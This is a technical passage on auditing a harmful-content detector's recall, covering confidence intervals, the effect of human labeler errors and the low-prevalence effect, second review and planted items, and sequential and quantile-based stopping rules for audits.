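To get an exact interval for recall, the auditor has to combine the bands. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (2015) does this for the difference between two groups in an experiment, and the same approach works here. With four groups, the auditor divides the 5% chance of error into four parts of 1.25%, calculates an exact interval for each group, and takes the worst and best combinations:

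lowest recall = lowest F / (lowest F + highest M)

highest recall = highest F / (highest F + lowest M)

For the example audit, this gives an interval of about 46% to 91%, more than twice as wide as the beta-binomial interval. The guarantee holds, but the interval is hardly useful because it allows for the worst case in every band at once.

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) discusses a better way to combine bands, published in 2024 by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, who describe the sum of separate bounds as needlessly conservative. Their method tests the overall total directly. To rule out a total of 3,000 missed harms, for example, it considers every way of dividing the 3,000 among the bands and rejects the total only if the labels contradict all of them. The method is for a weighted average, and recall is a ratio, but a claim about recall can be rewritten to fit. Recall is at least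 *r* exactly when

(1 − r) × F − r × M ≥ 0

and the left side is a weighted sum of the bands' harm rates. An auditor could test one value of *r* after another and keep those the data don't contradict. It would still be necessary to simulate how much narrower the resulting interval is in a recall audit.

An exact interval makes sense when someone else, such as a regulator or an opponent in a lawsuit, will rely on the guarantee. For an operator that tracks recall from month to month, an interval that achieves its stated coverage on average is usually enough, and its narrower width makes changes easier to see.

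### One-sided lower bounds

Often an auditor only needs to know whether recall is high enough, such as when an operator has promised that a detector catches at least 60% of some kind of harm. The auditor can then use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at the lower end. With the beta-binomial method, this bound is the 2,000th-lowest of the 40,000 values. In the example, it is 66%, compared with 64% for the lower end of the two-sided interval.

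The auditor has to choose between a two-sided interval and a one-sided bound before seeing the results. An auditor who computes a two-sided interval and then switches to a one-sided bound because the interval's lower limit, 64%, falls just short of a target has a higher chance of error than the reported 5%.

Good coverage of a two-sided interval doesn't guarantee a good one-sided bound. A two-sided 95% interval can lie above the true value too often and below it too rarely, yet still contain it 95% of the time. The Wilson interval has this problem for a single proportion. Webber expects the beta-binomial method with a prior of 0.5 to do better because its errors are balanced, but did not test it for one-sided bounds. When a claim about minimum recall depends mostly on an empty band, it is safer to base the claim on an exact upper limit for that band.

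### Intervals after importance sampling

The beta-binomial method assumes that everything in a band has the same selection probability. If the auditor has given each conversation its own, there is no single count of finds and labels per band to put into the formula. The usual solution is a normal interval calculated from the sampling weights. With *w* for the weight of a harmful conversation in the sample, its variance is approximately

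Var(recall) = [ sum over flagged harms of (1 − R)² × w² + sum over missed harms of R² × w² ] / (F + M)²

Dobi and colleagues use this type of interval for Pinterest's prevalence figures. Poms and colleagues correct for small samples by dividing the variance by 1 − Σw²/(Σw)², where w denotes the weights.

Suppose an audit finds these harms:

| Harms found | Weight of each | Harms they stand for |
|---|---|---|
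| 100 flagged | 60 | 6,000 |
| 20 missed | 40 | 800 |
| 4 missed | 150 | 600 |
| 1 missed | 600 | 600 |

Estimated recall is 75%, with a standard error of 6.8 points, and the small-sample correction hardly changes it. One conversation, with a weight of 600, accounts for 69% of the variance. If the sample had happened to miss it, estimated recall would have been 81%, with a standard error of 4.1 points. The normal method fails in the same way when a band is empty, but here the auditor would see no empty row in a table.

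Pinterest's system computes a bootstrap interval and also identifies days on which a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate. It sends those items to policy experts before anyone accepts a change as real. This catches heavily weighted items mislabeled as harmful, but it can't detect a heavily weighted item that never entered the sample.

Mathematical guarantees for these intervals mostly apply to large samples. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) considers collections where as few as one item in a million belongs to the class of interest. It proves that estimates from a sampling scheme that adapts as labels arrive approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. This result justifies a normal interval once the sample contains enough harm, but it doesn't establish whether 25 missed harms with very different weights are enough.

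Webber raises two more objections to unequal selection probabilities. The first is that variance formulas may require the probability that each pair of items enters the sample together. This problem is easy to avoid if a separate random draw decides whether each conversation enters the sample, as described in the previous section, because the probability for a pair is then the product of the two individual probabilities. The second objection, which still stands, is that normal intervals based on these formulas are no better than before at handling samples that contain no harm.

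Mixing in a uniform sample partly solves this problem. If no weight can exceed *W*, the rule of three extends to any group of conversations that the auditor defines before sampling. When the sample contains no harm from that group, the group could still hold up to about 3 × *W* missed harms. With half of the 3,000 labels drawn uniformly, *W* is 660 and the limit is 1,980. With a fifth drawn uniformly, the limit is 4,950.

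Newer methods offer guarantees for samples of any size by testing each possible harm rate with a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on successive labels that a proposed rate is wrong. If the rate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of the gambler ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The interval contains the rates for which the gambler hasn't reached $20. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) develops this approach for audits in which some items are more likely to be selected than others. The approach also lets the auditor check the results during labeling, which a later section covers.

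Two papers from 2026 aim to make such guaranteed intervals narrower. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* tries to match the width of a normal interval in large samples. *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* focuses on sampling from a finite collection, but accounting for the collection's finite size makes little difference when the auditor labels only a few percent of each band. These methods need an upper limit on the values they average. For weighted labels, that limit is the largest possible weight, so a few very large weights can make the interval wide even if none of them occurs in the sample.

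Giving each item its own selection probability thus makes it harder to compute a trustworthy interval. In the earlier comparison, it reduced the relative standard error of the missed-harm count only from 28% to 25%. For most recall audits, that gain is too small to justify giving up the beta-binomial method, so it is better to use a few score bands and sample each at a single rate.

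## What if the human auditors are wrong?

The calculations so far assume that every audit label is correct, but auditors make mistakes. When harm is rare, even a low error rate can badly distort an estimate of recall. Auditors make the detector look worse than it is when they mark benign conversations as harmful, and usually make it look better than it is when they overlook harm.

### Benign conversations marked as harmful

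Suppose the auditors recognize every harmful conversation but wrongly mark 0.5% of benign ones as harmful. The unflagged pile contains 988,000 benign conversations, so these mistakes add 4,940 to the 2,000 harms the detector really missed. Estimated recall falls to 6,000 / (6,000 + 6,940), or 46%, when true recall is 75%. The same error rate adds just 20 to the count of flagged harms, because only 4,000 flagged conversations are benign.

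In a random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations, the auditors would mark about 21 as harmful, but 15 of those would be benign. The 95% interval for recall would run from about 36% to 58%, which excludes the true value. More labels would narrow the interval without correcting the error. With 47,400 labels, it would run from 44% to 49%.

Even if the detector were perfect, flagging all 8,000 harms and nothing else, auditors with the same error rate would report 4,960 missed harms and a recall of 62%. To keep the example's estimate within 5 percentage points of the truth, they could wrongly mark no more than about one in 1,700 benign conversations as harmful.

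That standard is hard to meet even in simple tasks. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls. The researchers excluded nine people who reported a T in more than 45% of the displays without one, but the rest still reported a T in 1.1% of those displays. At that rate, estimated recall in the example would be 32%, and deciding whether a conversation breaks a policy is much harder than spotting a T.

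Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out, but this is unlikely when harm is rare. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested language models as annotators of tweets. One model, Zephyr, labeled 43.0% of the tweets hateful, the same share as in the reference labels, although it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and marked 23.9% of the others as hateful. With the same error rates on the example's unflagged conversations, its estimate of elusion would be 24% instead of 0.2%.

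### Harms that auditors overlook

Overlooked harms affect recall only if auditors overlook them at different rates in the flagged and unflagged samples. If they recognize a share *s₁* of the *F* flagged harms and a share *s₂* of the *M* missed ones, then

measured recall = s₁ × F / (s₁ × F + s₂ × M)

Auditors who overlook 30% of the harm in both samples would count 4,200 flagged harms and 1,400 missed ones, and would still estimate recall at 75%. But the harms that the detector missed are probably harder for people to recognize too. In the earlier mix, the detector missed 600 obvious harms and 1,400 subtle ones. If auditors recognize 95% of obvious harms and 50% of subtle ones, they will count 5,430 flagged harms and 1,270 missed ones, and estimate recall at 81%.

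Human raters and classifiers can miss the same harmful comments. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) describes raters of online comments who look for trigger words such as curse words, and who may judge a comment harmless if it has none. The paper also cites evidence that classifiers miss toxic comments without swear words, such as "She looks like a horse". If the auditor and the detector both rely on swear words, the audit won't reveal those misses.

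Lawyers also miss many relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack cite two studies in which human reviewers found, on average, 59.3% and 50.3% of the relevant documents. In the first study, individual results ranged from 25.2% to 79.9%. They conclude that a single qualified reviewer, working without quality control or software, is unlikely to do better than about 70% when judged against someone else's labels.

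For this reason, they call a recall estimate meaningless unless the labels behind it are independent of the review. Suppose a review finds 70% of the documents its own lawyers would call relevant, and those lawyers would identify only 70% of the documents an independent reviewer calls relevant. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, recall by the independent reviewer's standard is about 70% × 70%, or 49%. The independent reviewer makes mistakes too, so when measured recall is 70%, some of the missing 30% may reflect disagreement between reviewers rather than relevant documents the search missed.

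### Do people miss more when harm is rare?

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the original experiment in 2005, using an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, people detected about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one and about 70% when only 1% did. This is about a fourfold rise in the miss rate, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also reports.

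The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing an added case. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

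Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven were certainly visible. However, the two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their laboratory readings. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory.

In the example, these miss rates would bias the recall estimate upward. Suppose auditors overlook 12% of the harmful conversations the detector flagged and 30% of those it missed, because harm is common among flagged conversations and rare among unflagged ones. They would count 5,280 flagged harms and 1,400 missed ones, and estimate recall at 79% instead of the true 75%.

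*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It examined separately how well people distinguish targets from other items and how much evidence they want before reporting a target. Low prevalence had no reliable effect on people's ability to distinguish targets, but it made them much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. People who are more reluctant miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms.

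The true average effect may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The size of the effect in a harm audit is also uncertain, because most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, well above the example's elusion of 0.2%. The cause is unsettled too. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If that is right, shorter labeling sessions might reduce these misses.

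Most of these experiments used images, and the evidence on text is thinner and mixed. In a simulated office job with 300 emails, cyberattacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 5% or 20%. But *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite pattern when 138 students judged whether 240 short statements described mental illness. For about half of the students, the share of clear cases gradually fell from 33% to 4%, and these students began to call more of the ambiguous statements signs of illness. The effect was small and the study had limited statistical power, but a better-known 2018 study by Levari and colleagues had already found that people judged more research proposals unethical as clearly unethical ones became rarer.

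Feedback may explain the difference. Caruso and colleagues report that people who learn after each item whether they were right become more reluctant to report rare targets, while people who get no feedback broaden the category in some sorting tasks. Auditors who label conversations usually get no immediate feedback, so they could drift toward calling borderline conversations harmful. In the unflagged pile, that would distort the count more than overlooking harm. Overlooking 30% of the 2,000 harmful conversations the detector missed would remove 600 from the count, and wrongly marking just 0.06% of the benign conversations as harmful would add about as many.

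### Correcting for known error rates

If the auditors' error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect. Let *p* be the true share of harmful items in a pile, *s* the share of harms that auditors recognize and *f* the share of benign items they wrongly mark as harmful. The share they mark as harmful is then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for *p* gives the formula used earlier for a second model's verdicts, which epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

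p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose auditors recognize 70% of harms and wrongly mark 0.5% of benign conversations as harmful. Among the 990,000 unflagged conversations, they would mark 1,400 of the 2,000 missed harms and 4,940 benign conversations, so *q*, the share marked harmful, is 6,340 / 990,000, or 0.640%. The correction gives (0.640% − 0.5%) / (70% − 0.5%), or 0.202%, which matches the true count of 2,000 missed harms. The auditor has to correct the count of flagged harms in the same way.

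Knowing *f* precisely enough is difficult. The table gives the corrected estimate for different assumed values of *f*, treating the 6,000 flagged harms as known. As in the earlier example, the auditors recognize every harm and wrongly mark 0.5% of benign conversations as harmful, so *q* is 0.701%.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected missed harms | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3,982 | 60% |
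| 0.4% | 2,992 | 67% |
| 0.5% (correct) | 2,000 | 75% |
| 0.6% | 1,006 | 86% |
| 0.7% | 10 | 99.8% |
| 0.8% | −988 | Impossible (120%) |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in *f* changes the estimate by about 1,000 missed harms, half of the true number. When *f* is larger than *p*, most of the apparent harms are false, and the correction has to find a small number by subtracting two nearly equal ones. Errors in *s* have a fairly small effect. If the auditors recognize 70% of harms but the correction uses 80%, the corrected estimate is about 1,750 missed harms instead of 2,000.

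Sampling error adds to the problem. Suppose the auditor estimates *q* from 3,000 unflagged conversations and *f* from another 3,000 that are certainly benign. The corrected number of missed harms would then have a standard error of about 1,990, as large as the number itself, and roughly one estimate in six would be negative. Estimating *f* precisely enough to keep its contribution to the error within 20% would take nearly 120,000 certainly benign conversations. The correction also assumes that auditors make mistakes at the same rate on the test conversations as in the audit, although they make more mistakes on borderline conversations. For rare harm, it is therefore better to find and fix the wrong labels than to rely on this correction.

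### Second review and double labeling

The remedy that takes the least work is to have a second reviewer check every apparent missed harm. In the random sample of 3,000, this would take only 21 more labels. If the second reviewer rejects nine in ten of the conversations wrongly marked harmful and keeps the real harms, the errors add 494 missed harms to the estimate instead of 4,940, and estimated recall rises from 46% to 71%. The check matters more when the sample is drawn by score band, because each mistake is multiplied by its band's weight. With Neyman allocation, auditors would wrongly mark about eight of the 1,544 conversations from the lowest band as harmful, and each would count as 518 missed harms.

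The second reviewer should see the apparent harms mixed with benign conversations, without the first verdict. The harms found in the flagged sample need the same review. Otherwise, if a strict second reviewer rejected a tenth of the real harms in the unflagged sample, estimated recall would rise to 77%. A second review of apparent harms can't recover any that the first auditor overlooked, so removing only the conversations wrongly labeled harmful can turn an underestimate of recall into an overestimate.

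To find overlooked harms, someone has to reread conversations that the first auditor marked as benign. Rereading those in the highest unflagged band is more productive than choosing them at random. If auditors overlook 30% of harms, the sample of 3,000 contains about two overlooked ones, and a random selection of 500 apparently benign conversations would have about a 74% chance of including neither. In the Neyman sample, auditors would overlook about six of the highest unflagged band's 21 harms. A second auditor who is equally good but makes unrelated mistakes would find about four of those six by rereading some 400 conversations. A third person would have to settle the disagreements, since the second auditor also raises false alarms. Harms that both auditors overlook would still be missing.

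Having three people label each item and taking the majority vote works well if their mistakes are unrelated. A false-positive rate of 0.5% would fall to 0.0075%, and the estimate would then include about 74 missed harms that don't exist. A miss rate of 30% would fall to 22%. Grossman and Cormack note that e-discovery teams rarely use three labels per item. Doing so triples the labeling work, and people often make the same mistakes.

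*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a majority vote can make labels worse. Students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right about an item, adding people makes a wrong majority more likely.

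Having two people search together doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes tests of this and several other remedies. In those tests, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on double reading inconclusive because another study found a benefit.

### Blinding and mixed samples

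Auditors who know that the detector passed a conversation as benign may defer to it, or look harder for a reason to disagree. Blind, shuffled review, as in Grossman and Cormack's protocol, hides the detector's decision, and any explanation it gave should also be hidden from auditors. But blinded auditors can still misread the conversation itself, for example by missing coded language or taking a joke for a threat.

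Shuffling flagged and unflagged conversations together also makes harm less rare for the labeler. In the audit used to compare intervals, 25 of the 3,000 unflagged conversations were harmful, or 0.8%. Adding the 500 flagged ones raises the share to 9%. It is unclear whether that is enough to make labelers more attentive, since the students in Epping and colleagues' experiment missed half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets.

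The next table assumes that mixing works as well as it could, lowering auditors' miss rate for unflagged harms from 30% to 12%, the same as for flagged harms. It also assumes that auditors wrongly mark 0.5% of benign conversations as harmful in every case, and that the second review corrects all of these mistakes without removing any real harms.

| Procedure | Flagged harms counted | Missed harms counted | Estimated recall |
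|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, one label | 5,300 | 6,340 | 46% |
| Mixed samples, one label | 5,300 | 6,700 | 44% |
| Separate samples, with second review | 5,280 | 1,400 | 79% |
| Mixed samples, with second review | 5,280 | 1,760 | 75% |

Mixing alone slightly worsens the estimate, because the auditors find more of the real missed harms while their false positives remain. Only the combination gives the right estimate. Mixing could even raise the false-positive rate if auditors come to expect more harm.

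### Planted harms

An auditor can also plant conversations already known to be harmful and count how many the labelers find. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If labelers recognize 70 of 100 planted harms, their true recognition rate for harms of that kind is probably between 60% and 79%, and the 70% figure can serve as *s* in the correction above. The planted items should be left out of the estimate of missed harm.

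Planting may also make people find more targets. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, a T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and mixing 50 extra displays with a T into 250 ordinary ones increased detection without raising false alarms. In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When the planted targets were all the same letter, students found more of that letter but no more of the other. Planting threats may therefore not help labelers detect self-harm, and nobody can plant a new kind of abuse before someone has found it. The harms available for planting also tend to be easy to recognize, so the labelers' success with them probably overstates *s*.

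*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

Epping and colleagues ran a larger test with 290 annotators on a commercial labeling platform. A fifth of the unlabeled cell images were cancerous, and annotators received feedback only on other images, whose answers were already known. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the known images from 20% to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. With the share left at 20%, asking for probabilities, averaging nine answers and adjusting them against the known images gave the lowest miss rate, about 9%, and raised false alarms only to about 3%. That is worthwhile when a fifth of items are positive, but in the example's unflagged pile, a 3% false-positive rate would count almost 30,000 harmless items as missed harms and give a recall estimate of about 15%.

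Planted harms don't measure false positives, which are benign conversations that auditors label harmful. Planting benign conversations is a poor way to measure them because it would take so many, so a second review of the apparent harms is still necessary.

### Mistakes and real disagreement about harm

Some conflicting labels reflect sincere disagreement rather than mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* notes that one rater may mark any comment with a curse word as toxic to save time, while another sincerely believes that such comments are toxic. Both give the same label, but only the first would change it after reading more carefully. To tell a mistake from a sincere disagreement, the auditor can have the two people whose labels conflict reread the item with the written policy and explain their verdicts. If one of them withdraws a label, that label was a mistake. If both keep their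 labels, the policy is unclear or they disagree about what counts as harm.

The direction of the disagreements can also be a clue, because careless slips should go both ways. In Zeng and colleagues' study of chatbot logs, one author relabeled 107 items without seeing the language-model judge's labels and disagreed with the judge on eight. The human was the more liberal rater in six of these, which suggests a broader idea of what counts. But with only eight disagreements, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

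Where people really disagree, recall depends on whose view counts. Suppose three annotators label every conversation in the example:

| Annotators who call it harmful | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 4,500 | 600 |
| Two | 1,500 | 1,400 |
| One | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| None | 3,000 | 980,000 |

The detector's decisions are the same under every rule, but its recall is not:

| Rule for calling a conversation harmful | Flagged harms | Missed harms | Recall |
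|---|---|---|---|
| All three annotators agree | 4,500 | 600 | 88% |
| A majority agrees | 6,000 | 2,000 | 75% |
| An expert decides | 5,800 | 2,520 | 70% |
| Any annotator says so | 7,000 | 10,000 | 41% |

The expert in this example accepts all the unanimous cases, 80% of those with two votes and 10% of those with one. A real expert might also recognize harm that all three annotators missed, which would lower recall further. The any-annotator rule gives the lowest figure partly because it counts every annotator's false alarms. If three annotators each wrongly mark 0.5% of benign conversations, and their mistakes are independent, about 1.5% will get at least one vote. Adding annotators then makes the detector look worse even if the conversations stay the same.

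But a single vote isn't always a mistake. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) tested a method for finding unreported cases, partly on online comments that counted as toxic if a majority of annotators said so. Among comments labeled as not toxic, those that its model rated as likely toxic had more votes for "toxic" than the rest. The paper calls these "hidden toxic" comments and suggests reviewing them further.

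Any published recall figure should come with the rule used to decide what counts as harm. In the news comments that Wei and colleagues used, at least ten annotators labeled each comment, and it counted as toxic if half of them said so. The keyword filter's recall of about a third applies only to that definition. An auditor who collects several labels per item should keep the individual votes and choose the main rule before seeing the results. A platform with a written policy has a good reason to let trained experts decide, because the policy defines what the detector is supposed to find. If users or affected groups often see harm where the experts don't, a second recall figure based on their labels would show how much recall depends on whose labels are used.

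## Can an audit stop early or be reused?

An audit can stop early if the auditor fixes the stopping rule before labeling starts. The auditor can reuse the labels if nobody has used them to choose or improve the detector. How much labeling an early stop saves depends on whether the auditor wants to estimate recall or only to test whether it meets a minimum, such as 75%.

An estimate has to be precise whatever the recall turns out to be. According to Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, the direct method described earlier needs about 400 / ρ labels, where ρ is prevalence, to estimate recall within about 5 percentage points. In the example collection, this is 50,000 labels. A test can stop as soon as recall is clearly above or below the bar, which may take far fewer labels.

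### Accepting only a sample with no missed harm

The cheapest test, known in e-discovery as accept-on-zero, draws a random sample of unflagged conversations and accepts the detector only if none of them is harmful. A detector exactly at the bar *B* has an elusion of about ρ × (1 − B). By the zero-harm bound, it has only a 5% chance of passing if the sample size is

n = 3 / (ρ × (1 − B))

For a bar of 75% this is 12 / ρ, or 1,500 labels in the example.

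Good detectors usually fail such a test too. With 1,500 labels, a detector with 90% recall passes only 30% of the time, and a detector needs recall above 94% to be more likely to pass than fail.

The formula also requires the prevalence, which the auditor may not know. If the prevalence were 0.4% instead of 0.8%, a detector with 75% recall would pass 22% of the time instead of 5%. As Dimm points out, a reviewer can also turn a rejection into an acceptance by calling a single borderline document irrelevant.

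An auditor whose detector fails may be tempted to draw another sample. If recall is exactly 75%, the detector has a 5% chance of passing on each new sample and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### Testing in several stages

Dimm's alternative samples the whole collection and compares the number of relevant documents found so far with the number that the search had retrieved. If the result is clear, the test ends. Otherwise the auditor enlarges the sample, up to about 400 relevant documents. For a test centered on 75% recall, the limits are:

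| Harmful conversations found so far | Reject if the detector flagged | Accept if it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 or fewer | 24 or more |
| 50 | 32 or fewer | 43 or more |
| 100 | 69 or fewer | 82 or more |
| 200 | 145 or fewer | 156 or more |
| 400 | 300 or fewer | 301 or more |

Dimm chose the limits so that the total risk of a wrong decision across all five stages is at most 2.5% when true recall is below 70% or above 80%. The next table compares the two tests, using his average sample sizes and the example's prevalence.

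| True recall | Chance of passing accept-on-zero | Chance of passing the multi-stage test | Average labels, multi-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8% | Under 2.5% | 6,600 |
| 70% | 3% | At most 2.5% | 20,900 |
| 75% | 5% | About 50% | 34,000 |
| 80% | 9% | At least 97.5% | 22,800 |
| 90% | 30% | Over 97.5% | 6,200 |
| 95% | 55% | Over 97.5% | 4,300 |

At 90% recall, the multi-stage test needs about an eighth of the 50,000 labels that an estimate would take. But a detector with exactly 75% recall passes half the time, so this test only protects against recall below 70%. An auditor who has promised at least 75% should center the test on 80%. In Dimm's version with a 5% risk on each side, testing a detector with 90% recall would then take about 6,700 labels on average. That is over four times as many as accept-on-zero needs, but the detector would pass at least 95% of the time.

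The test counts every harmful conversation equally, so it can't use score bands. At a recall of 75%, about 20,000 labels divided among bands would estimate recall as precisely as 50,000 labels from a simple random sample. When recall is close to the bar, a banded audit of fixed size therefore needs fewer labels than the multi-stage test.

The auditor can't reuse the test sample to estimate recall. A detector accepted at the first stage has caught 24 or 25 of 25 harms, so its recall in the sample is at least 96%, even if its true recall is 85%.

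### Checking the result after every batch

Auditors often take a less careful approach, recalculating recall after each batch of labels and stopping when it looks good enough. *Sequential testing in classifier evaluation yields biased estimates of effectiveness* (Webber, Bagdouri and colleagues, 2013) identified the resulting bias. *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues, 2013) explains how it arises when developers keep training a classifier and testing it on the same sample. The estimates fluctuate around the true value, and training is more likely to stop when the estimate is too high than when it is too low.

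Repeated checking also makes ordinary confidence intervals less reliable. Suppose true recall is exactly 75%, and the auditor will claim that it is higher as soon as the lower end of an ordinary 95% interval rises above 75%. With one check, the auditor has about a 2.5% chance of making this false claim. With ten equally spaced checks, that chance rises to about 10%, and if labeling and checking continued without limit, a false claim would become almost certain.

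Stopping when the interval is narrow enough also biases the estimate. Intervals for recall tend to be narrowest when the sample happens to contain few missed harms, so the audit would tend to stop when it had underestimated their number.

The simplest remedy, proposed by Bagdouri and colleagues, is to test only once. Developers finish the classifier using any methods they like, then choose a sample size and draw a fresh random sample for the test. They can use rough estimates made during development to choose the size, since a classifier far above the target needs a smaller sample. If those estimates are biased, the classifier may fail the test more often than expected, but the test remains valid. Bagdouri and colleagues used F1 in their experiments, but the argument applies equally to recall.

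An auditor who wants to keep looking can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* traces the idea to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction, which divides the permitted chance of error δ among all possible stopping points. The share for the *n*th label and the resulting margin are

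δₙ = 6δ / (π² n²)

margin = √( ln(2 / δₙ) / (2n) )

Here π is the constant, about 3.14, and the shares add up to δ. After 3,000 labels, the margin is 5.8 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for an elusion of 0.2%. The formula allows for the random variation of a rate near 50%, which is far larger than that of a rate near zero.

The betting method described earlier suits rare harm better. If the prevalence is assumed known, a detector at the 75% bar has an elusion of 0.2%, and the gambler bets that elusion is lower. A gambler who stakes everything on each label being benign gains 0.2% per benign label and loses nearly everything at the first missed harm. Turning $1 into $20 this way takes 1,500 benign labels in a row, so the bet is equivalent to the accept-on-zero test.

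A gambler who stakes half gains 0.1% per benign label and loses half at each missed harm. Reaching $20 now takes 3,000 benign labels, plus about 700 for each missed harm found. If the detector's recall is 90%, the gambler reaches $20 after about 6,700 labels on average. If recall is 75% or less, the chance of reaching $20 is at most 5%, however long the labeling continues.

No stopping rule can make the labeling arbitrarily short. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove a lower limit for audits that must rule out *m* or more missed items in an unflagged pile of *N*. Even if the detector missed nothing, an audit that has a 5% risk of error and almost always passes such a detector must label about 0.95 × N / m unflagged items on average. In the example, ruling out 2,000 missed harms takes an average of at least 470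 labels, so no such audit can save more than about two thirds of the 1,500 labels that accept-on-zero needs.

### Treating the recall target as a quantile

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) avoids repeated estimates. It considers technology-assisted reviews in which lawyers must decide when to stop reading. Every relevant document has a place in the reading order, and the review reaches 80% recall at the 80% quantile of those places, where 80% of the relevant documents have appeared.

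Before the review, separate reviewers label a random sample that contains *r* relevant documents. The review then stops once it has reached *j* of them, where *j* is the smallest number for which

P( Binomial(r, 0.8) ≥ j ) ≤ 5%

For a sample of 50 relevant documents, *j* is 45. If the review reaches the 45th before achieving 80% recall, at least 45 of the 50 sampled documents must be among the first 80% of relevant documents found, which happens less than 5% of the time. The rule therefore guarantees that at least 95% of random samples lead to a recall of 80% or more, however good or bad the ranking is. Because *j* depends only on the sample size and the target, watching the review's progress does not weaken this guarantee.

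An auditor can use the same rule to choose a detector's threshold. The auditor finds *r* harmful conversations by random sampling, ranks them by score and sets the threshold at the *j*th highest score. The table applies this to the example, assuming harm is evenly spread within each band.

| Harmful conversations in the sample | Labels needed to find them | Threshold at | Average true recall | Conversations flagged at that recall |
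|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1,750 | 14th score | 93% | 147,000 |
| 50 | 6,250 | 45th score | 88% | 45,000 |
| 106 | 13,250 | 92nd score | 86% | 28,000 |
| 457 | 57,100 | 380th score | 83% | 23,000 |

The certified recall is 80% in every row. A larger sample lets the operator meet that target with fewer flags, because a small sample requires a wide safety margin. Lewis and colleagues found the same tradeoff on news articles. For one category, the most laborious of 100 simulated reviews took 14 times as much work when the sample contained 14 relevant documents as when it contained 30. For a rare category, where finding each relevant document for the sample meant labeling about 410 others, the smallest sample required the least work overall.

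Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, define a method's reliability as the probability that it reaches an acceptable recall, here 70%. Their target method picks ten relevant documents at random, then continues the search without knowledge of the ten until it has found them all. They prove that its reliability is at least 95%. Lewis and colleagues show that the method is a special case of their own rule, and that nine documents would be enough for 95% reliability. Because the method must find every sampled document, a single wrong label can greatly prolong the search.

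Cormack and Grossman think the target method requires too much review when relevant documents are rare. They also propose the knee method, which needs no random sample and stops when the search has begun to yield far fewer relevant documents. It did well on 555 search topics, but that evidence covers only those topics and one search system. The target method's guarantee holds for any collection, so an operator whose detector faces new kinds of harm has more reason to want it.

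### Choosing a threshold on the audit sample

An operator who uses the same audit labels to choose the threshold and to measure recall will usually report too high a figure. Suppose a random sample contains 25 harmful conversations, and the operator sets the threshold so that the detector flags exactly 20 of them. Measured recall is then 80%, but true recall averages 77% and is below 80% in 62% of such audits.

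The quantile rule corrects for this by setting the threshold at the 24th score instead of the 20th. Alternatively, the auditor can list a few thresholds before labeling. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to test such a list on one shared sample, using the fact that raising the threshold can't reduce the harm missed. The auditor starts with the lowest threshold and moves up until one fails, then uses the last one that passed. Each test can allow the full 5% risk, because the procedure goes wrong only if it passes the first threshold that misses too much.

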